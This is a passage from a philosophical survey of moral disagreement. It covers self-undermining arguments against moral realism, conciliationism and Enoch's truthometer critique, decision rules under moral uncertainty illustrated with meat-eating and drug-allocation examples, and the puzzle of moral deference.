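Philosophers also disagree about moral realism, and about whether moral disagreement is evidence against it. Enoch uses these disagreements to object to his opponents' argument. If apparently faultless disagreement about a question shows that it has no true answer, then there is no true answer about whether this argument is sound. He asks whether it is plausible that someone could reject gender equality without any cognitive shortcoming, but that no one could reject an argument from disagreement without one.

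In *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, Sampson argues that four kinds of argument from disagreement undermine themselves. The objection is strongest against one that Brian Leiter takes from Nietzsche. Moral philosophers have disagreed about the foundations of ethics for over two thousand years, and followers of Kant almost never become utilitarians. Leiter explains this by saying that philosophers adopt the theories that meet their psychological needs, and that there are no moral facts to prevent this. When critics pointed out that metaphysics and epistemology are just as contentious, Leiter accepted that those subjects might have no facts either. But his claim about what best explains long disagreement among experts is itself a claim in metaphysics or epistemology, so if those subjects have no facts, there is no fact about whether his claim is correct.

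Sampson calls Mackie's argument the most famous of this type, but Mackie seems less exposed than Leiter. He never held that all persistent disagreement shows an absence of facts, and his explanation, that people hold their views because of how they live, applies only to moral codes. It would be odd to explain people's views about inference to the best explanation that way. A defender of Mackie could instead say that philosophers disagree about realism because the subject is hard and the arguments are inconclusive. But realists say much the same about moral disagreement, and the defender would need to explain why realists aren't entitled to say it.

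Two of Sampson's other targets rely on disputed claims about when a belief is justified. Justin Horn starts from *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting one's judgements about cases and one's general principles until they fit together. He argues that if equally careful people use this method and still disagree about whether trees have value apart from their usefulness, the method isn't reliable enough to justify moral beliefs. Sampson replies that epistemologists use the same method and also disagree, including about the principles Horn needs.

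Cosker-Rowland argued in 2016 that there may be no fact about whether eating meat, for example, is wrong. On this view, if perfectly informed and rational people would still disagree about it, they would have to suspend judgement, so nobody could discover the answer, and a moral fact that nobody could discover would make no difference to how anyone should live. Sampson objects that ideal reasoners might also disagree about whether disagreement requires them to suspend judgement. By the argument's own standard, there would then be no fact about whether it does.

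McGrath doesn't deny that there are moral facts, so she avoids the problem Leiter faces. But Sampson lists her among philosophers who argue from conciliationism, which many capable philosophers reject. Her principle that CONTROVERSIAL beliefs are not knowledge therefore seems to be CONTROVERSIAL itself, and if it is, then by her own standard nobody knows that it is true.

Conciliationists have tried to escape this problem. Tomas Bogardus says the equal weight view is obviously true, so anyone who denies it isn't a peer on the matter. Elga exempts conciliationism from its own advice because he thinks a method for forming beliefs would be incoherent if it could recommend its own rejection. Christensen replies that you could be certain of conciliationism, as Elga recommends, only if you thought yourself infallible on the subject or extraordinarily lucky. Sampson doesn't need to settle this exchange,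 because philosophers dispute each defence and a conciliationist therefore can't confidently rely on any of them. Christensen himself accepts that conciliationists shouldn't be confident in their view.

Sampson concludes that nobody should accept a sceptical conclusion on the basis of such an argument, but adds that this doesn't make conciliationism false. McGrath's argument can still weaken your claim to moral knowledge, even if you don't know that its premises are true. If you think her principle is about as likely to be true as false, you have to allow a substantial chance that you don't know whether abortion is permissible, which makes it hard to insist that you do.

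### Does McGrath's argument spread beyond ethics?

If McGrath's principle ruled out too much knowledge outside ethics, that would be a reason to reject it. Cosker-Rowland accepts that it may rule out a good deal of philosophical knowledge, since philosophers have no independent check on their accuracy either, but sees this as a problem only if the principle then undermines itself. For most other subjects, Cosker-Rowland's exemptions for simpler theories and unanswered arguments limit how much knowledge the principle rules out. These exemptions also help with Thomas Kelly's case of a Holocaust denier, because antisemitism often explains why such a person denies the Holocaust.

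Jason Decker and Daniel Groll, who raised the cases of the young-earth creationists and Marilyn vos Savant, also argue from an example in which Alice has to catch a train to appear in court. She has studied the timetable again and again, and believes her friend Beth has too. Alice is on the platform when Beth phones to say the train doesn't leave for another hour. Alice can still know when it leaves. Two people who had checked so carefully would hardly ever get different answers, so one of them is probably drunk, lying or confused. Alice can rule this out more easily for herself than for Beth. Decker and Groll think people who have checked their moral beliefs in the ordinary way can reason like Alice.

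Cosker-Rowland disagrees, because sober and careful people often think a moral question through and reach different answers. We see our friends do it, and philosophers publish their reasoning for everyone to inspect. So a moral opponent's dissent isn't evidence that she is drunk or hasn't thought the matter through. This seems right, and compatible with what Enoch says about Joan and John. Dan can believe that either he or Dana has made a mistake without any reason to think it was Dana.

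Famine relief may be an exception. If Enoch is right about self-interest, people who agree with Singer can explain why most others don't, and self-interest can hardly explain their own view. As with eating meat, this meets McGrath's challenge to King but not her demand that they find fault with every dissenter.

### Not just a truthometer

Enoch says in a footnote to his paper on realism that people should perhaps lose some confidence in their moral beliefs when they learn that others disagree. Other people's opinions are part of the evidence, and a realist can respond to evidence like anyone else. His *Not just a truthometer* (2010), which isn't a reply to McGrath, discusses how to respond to disagreement on any subject.

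A truthometer is a device with a certain probability of being right. If two equally reliable thermometers show different temperatures, you have no reason to prefer either. Enoch thinks the equal weight view is attractive mainly because it treats you and your peer in the same way, as two truthometers. But you can't treat yourself only as a truthometer, because you have to use your own judgement to decide what to believe, including about how reliable each thermometer is.

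The same goes for judging other people, as Lee illustrates in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*. Lee thinks a mousse is made from a chocolate called Guanaja, and his friend Solomon thinks it is made from Caraïbe. Lee has so far considered Solomon his peer about chocolate. But he could judge Solomon's reliability only by how often Solomon had been right, and for that he had to rely largely on his own view of what was right. When Solomon now says something that seems false to Lee, Lee counts it as another mistake. On Enoch's view, this gives Lee some reason to think Solomon less reliable than himself, unless there is a special reason not to, such as Lee being drunk.

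This looks like the bootstrapping that Elga finds absurd in his horse race example, and like bias in one's own favour. According to Lee, Peter (2019) objects that Solomon may seem wrong only because Lee has made a mistake. Christensen argues that if the disagreement is evidence against Solomon, it is equally evidence against Lee.

Enoch answers that Lee's reason for trusting Solomon less is that the mousse is made from Guanaja and Solomon believes that it isn't. The disagreement alone would count equally against both of them. An outsider who hasn't tasted the mousse should trust them equally, but Lee has tasted it. Enoch admits that Lee's reasoning begs the question against Solomon. He thinks everyone has to beg the question in this way at some point, because people who couldn't rely on their own judgement until they had independently confirmed it would have to give up all their beliefs.

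Lee isn't persuaded. He knows that he makes mistakes about chocolate, and that Solomon is just as convinced that Lee is wrong. Since these facts are also part of Lee's evidence, he can't reasonably trust himself more just because Solomon seems wrong to him.

Enoch is right that nobody can do without self-trust. When you disagree with someone like Vavova's Clarisse, you may have to rely on your own judgement that murder is wrong. But Lee can set aside his opinion about one mousse and still judge Solomon by years of conversations. Two old friends who disagree about eating meat can do the same, so the need for self-trust gives neither of them much reason to consider the other less reliable.

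## Acting and deferring under moral uncertainty

Two friends who disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat still have to decide what to eat. If the disagreement makes them less confident, they face *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral claims are true rather than about ordinary facts. Someone can know exactly how a pig lived and died and still be unsure whether eating it is wrong.

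In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that almost every theory of peer disagreement supports some uncertainty about contested moral questions, because ethics is hard and either side may have made a mistake. They also cite psychological studies in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. They expect people to be overconfident in ethics too, although those studies used questions with checkable answers.

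### Dinner with a peer

Suppose your credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.05 and a peer's is 0.65. On the simplest version of the equal weight view, you both move to the average, 0.35. Suppose eating meat is worth 5 units to you, minus 50 if it is wrong, and abstaining is worth 0. The expected value of eating meat, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, is then 5 − 50*p*, where *p* is your credence that it is wrong. Moving from 0.05 to 0.35 lowers the expected value from 2.5 to −12.5. It equals the value of abstaining when *p* is 0.10.

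MacAskill and his co-authors think you should choose the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness", their term for the strength of the reasons for an option. A rival rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the moral view you find most probable. If your probability that eating meat is wrong is 0.35, you still think it is probably permissible, so on this rule you may eat it.

| Credence that eating meat is wrong | Expected value of eating | Highest expected value | Most probable view |
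|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (you, at first) | +2.5 | eat | may eat |
| 0.35 (both, after averaging) | −12.5 | abstain | may eat |
| 0.65 (your peer, at first) | −27.5 | abstain | abstain |

How conciliation affects your actions depends on the decision rule you follow. If you and your peer both maximise expected value, you give up meat and your peer continues to abstain. If you both follow the most probable view, you continue to eat meat and your peer may start.

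The result doesn't depend on averaging the credences. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, a common alternative, gives about 0.24, still well above 0.10. In a weighted average, your peer's credence needs only slightly more than a twelfth of the weight to take you past 0.10, so someone with a fairly steadfast view might have to give up meat too.

The stakes matter more, because eating would still have the higher expected value at 0.35 if the loss from being wrong were less than about 14 units. An early version of the argument, in the Uehiro Centre's *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), sets the stakes very high by claiming that if killing animals for food is wrong, it is roughly as bad as murder. But someone can think eating meat may be wrong without thinking it may be anything like murder.

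MacAskill and colleagues show how one might estimate the stakes for famine relief, where about $3,200 saves a child's life. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much to raise a drowning child's chance of survival by even 10 percentage points. So if Peter Singer is right about famine relief, the reason to give the money is at least ten times as strong as the reason to keep it would be if he is wrong. A credence of 0.1 in Singer's view is then enough to make keeping the money inappropriate. They are no longer sure of their intuition about the drowning child when the increase is only one percentage point.

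### Following the most probable view

Such estimates assume that stakes are comparable across moral views. My Favourite Theory, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014, is appealing partly because it doesn't need this assumption. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) likens comparing stakes to finding an exchange rate between two currencies. Some utilitarians want to increase total well-being and others want to increase the average. Any exchange rate between the two other than one to one seems arbitrary, but at one to one the average view will hardly ever matter, because almost nothing anyone does changes the average much.

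Eating meat is an easier case, because both sides can agree on what the meal is worth and disagree only about how much the animal matters. MacAskill and colleagues use a similar case to argue against My Favourite Theory. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100. Splitting it equally would give each of them 49. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare.

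Splitting the drug has an expected value of 73.5, compared with 50 for giving it all to either patient. But splitting is slightly wrong on both views, so My Favourite Theory rules it out. Susan would have to let one patient die and take an even chance of doing something terrible, which seems reckless.

The theory's verdict also depends on how finely you divide moral views. Your 0.65 credence that eating meat is permissible might be split among three theories, each with less than 0.35. If a single theory accounts for the other 0.35, that theory is your favourite and you may not eat meat. Gustafsson and Torpman's own version also has you follow the next most probable theory when your favourite permits both options. That would rule out eating meat unless the 5 units were a strong enough reason to make abstaining wrong.

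Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory for a reason that doesn't depend on comparing stakes. Suppose you find two theories equally likely and know that a new article will soon raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory the article supports and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory implies that you should choose the risky option whichever theory the article supports.

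But whichever theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the article will support it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. You therefore know in advance that always choosing the safe option, worth 4, is the better plan on both theories.

Gustafsson argues that other rules that avoid comparing stakes have the same problem. They include the statistical method that MacAskill and colleagues fall back on when they find no basis for comparison. Maximising expected value therefore looks like the best rule for cases like Susan's, but it is much less clear what to do when the stakes can't be compared.

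### Is it wrong to take moral risks?

Weatherson (2014) argues in *Running Risks Morally* that moral uncertainty shouldn't guide action in any of these ways. He compares two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains syrup, but it might contain arsenic, so using it would be seriously wrong. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu, and she has studied the arguments and is almost sure that eating steak is permissible. Weatherson stipulates that she is right and holds that she may eat the steak despite her doubts.

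His reason is that the two women would act from different motives. Carla can leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so he thinks she could refuse the steak only out of a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Following Michael Smith, he calls this motive a fetish. Good people care about their friends, honesty and justice, and not just about doing what is right.

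Weatherson applies this to a case from Dan Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee accept the first, but four think the second, which involves slightly less paperwork, would be a moral catastrophe. Weatherson thinks Frank should listen to the four if they know of harms he doesn't, but ignore them if they know the same facts and merely accept a Kantian theory that he rejects.

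Andrew Sepielli replies in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016) that Martha can be moved by the cow's interests even though she isn't sure they matter. People often act without being sure, as when they drive to a shop that may be closed. He adds that a bad motive wouldn't show that the rule Martha acts on is false. His reply seems right, and it applies to Frank too. Frank can care about whether a plan uses patients merely as a means while doubting that this is what makes actions wrong.

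The simplest rule against moral risk is that it is wrong to do what might be wrong when you have a safe alternative. Weatherson has a better objection to this rule. Someone who accepts it and has any doubt about whether eating meat is permissible can infer that it is wrong for her, so she can't coherently remain in doubt. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the problem by distinguishing what morality requires from what it is reasonable to do when you don't know what it requires. Susan can reasonably split the drug while knowing that some other choice is morally better.

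They also describe a case in which Martha's kind of uncertainty is hard to separate from Carla's. Sophie thinks it is wrong to eat a chicken if chickens are persons, but she isn't sure whether they are. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If factual uncertainty mattered but moral uncertainty didn't, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

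Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, objects that if moral risk affected what people should do, a false moral view would excuse the people who hold it. Weatherson adapts an example from Harman's earlier work in which Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's education but not his daughter's and sincerely thinks this is right. He should feel guilty when he sees his mistake. But a rule for acting under uncertainty can use the credences people ought to have rather than the ones they actually have, and Hannibal probably had good reason to be less confident.

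Capable philosophers disagree about the rule, so a conciliationist may need a further rule for acting on that uncertainty, and peers may disagree about the further rule too. Sepielli acknowledges this threat of a regress and offers a solution elsewhere. The problem is less serious than it sounds when you are choosing dinner, because maximising expected value requires you to abstain at 0.35, My Favourite Theory usually permits abstaining, and Weatherson agrees that tofu is permissible. Public policy is harder because, as Weatherson points out, a legislator who bans meat or abortion also takes a serious moral risk by interfering with people's liberty.

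### Keeping some moral beliefs

Küspert argues in *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* that conciliation offers a way out of moral scepticism, even though it may seem to lead there if it leaves people unsure about every contested moral question. If a peer's disagreement counts against your belief, a peer's agreement should count in its favour, because how much you trust her judgement shouldn't depend on whether she agrees with you. By the same reasoning, people who ignore disagreement can't use agreement as support.

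One objection is that a peer who agrees with you for the same reason gives you no new reason. Küspert answers that the peer's agreement still supports your interpretation of that reason, just as disagreement may call it into question. Agreement may also seem to add nothing because you go on believing what you did before. Küspert says this is because you expected the peer to agree. The agreement would have mattered more if you had expected disagreement.

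Like Vavova's point about the number of peers on each side, this helps little with beliefs on which peers are evenly divided. Küspert adds that conciliationists suspend judgement only until agreement grows, whereas a sceptic suspends it permanently. This is a real difference, but the prospect of agreement doesn't help anyone decide what to eat tonight, and agreement might grow for bad reasons.

Turnbull and Sampson, in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, assume a steadfast view and try to make it less dogmatic. In their example, Peyton thinks eating meat is wrong. Her peer Brenna thinks it is permissible, partly because their culture accepts it, a fact Peyton considers irrelevant. Turnbull and Sampson think Peyton can keep believing that eating meat is wrong while admitting that the considerations Brenna considers relevant don't support that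 belief.

Critics of similar beliefs say that anyone who holds a belief she thinks her evidence doesn't support must think she is right by luck. Peyton avoids this objection because she thinks her own considerations do support her belief. But this also makes her concession to Brenna small, because a dogmatist could just as easily admit that his opponents would be right if they were right about what matters.

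Turnbull and Sampson also allow Peyton to lower her credence while keeping her belief. Someone on Brenna's side could do the same. If her credence that eating meat is wrong rose from 0.05 to 0.15, she could still believe that it is permissible, but the expected value of eating it in the earlier example would be −2.5. If she maximises expected value, she has to give up meat even though she still believes that eating it is permissible.

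### Taking someone else's word

Raising your credence from 0.05 to 0.35 because of a peer's opinion goes part of the way towards *moral deference*, adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for it yourself. Many philosophers find moral deference odd. You believe a railway clerk who tells you when your train leaves, but something seems to be missing if you give up meat because a friend says that eating it is wrong and you have no idea why it would be.

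In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), McGrath asks why deferring to others on purely moral questions should seem odd if moral realism is true. Deference is "pure" when it concerns the moral question itself rather than a factual one, such as how farmers treat pigs. If there are moral facts, it is unclear why people shouldn't learn them from others, as they learn about trains.

Moral questions are about what one should do, but that can't explain why deferring on them seems odd. Etiquette is also about what one should do, and as *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* notes, deferring on etiquette isn't odd. The difficulty of identifying moral experts isn't the whole explanation either, since moral deference still seems odd when an example stipulates that the adviser is reliable.

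In 2009 Alison Hills argued that adults usually have strong reasons not to defer even to moral experts, because morality requires understanding as well as true belief. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it and work out what follows for other cases, such as wearing leather. Someone who only takes a friend's word for it may know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't act for the reasons that make it wrong.

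Hills's argument explains why deference feels second best, but it may apply too widely. People also rely on moral intuitions without knowing why they are correct, and this doesn't usually seem odd. Deference can even lead to understanding, as in a child's moral education. The argument also doesn't count much against conciliation, because becoming less sure of a belief doesn't require you to accept a new one that you don't understand, and friends who have argued for years already know each other's reasons.

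In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference but argues that it is sometimes a duty. According to Enoch, people must minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and this can require them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose you are right about 70% of a certain kind of question and your adviser is right about 90%. If you rely on your own judgement instead of your adviser's, you triple the chance of acting wrongly. When the decision is about someone else's medical treatment, the patient bears that extra risk for the sake of your moral understanding.

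Enoch's argument assumes that moral risk affects what people should do, which Weatherson rejects. It also assumes that you can tell who is more reliable. If McGrath is right that nobody can identify moral experts, you will often have no one to defer to, and deferring to someone who merely seems wise could make matters worse.

But the adviser in this example doesn't have to be an expert, only more reliable than you are on the question. Your own changes of mind may give you some evidence that she is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating a change of mind as a sign that you were previously overconfident. If you have changed your mind about several moral questions, and each time adopted a view your friend already held, you have some reason to defer to her about the next one. But your friend may just have been quicker to follow a fashion, so this isn't the independent check that McGrath asks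 for.

A peer is no more reliable than you are, so exchanging your belief for hers wouldn't reduce the risk. You can reduce it by choosing a safer option, such as abstaining from meat, or by thinking further. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought much more about the value of chimpanzees' welfare. They think she should buy it before treating anyone. The letter would include her future self's reasons as well as her conclusions, so it could also give Susan some of the understanding that Hills thinks deference doesn't provide.
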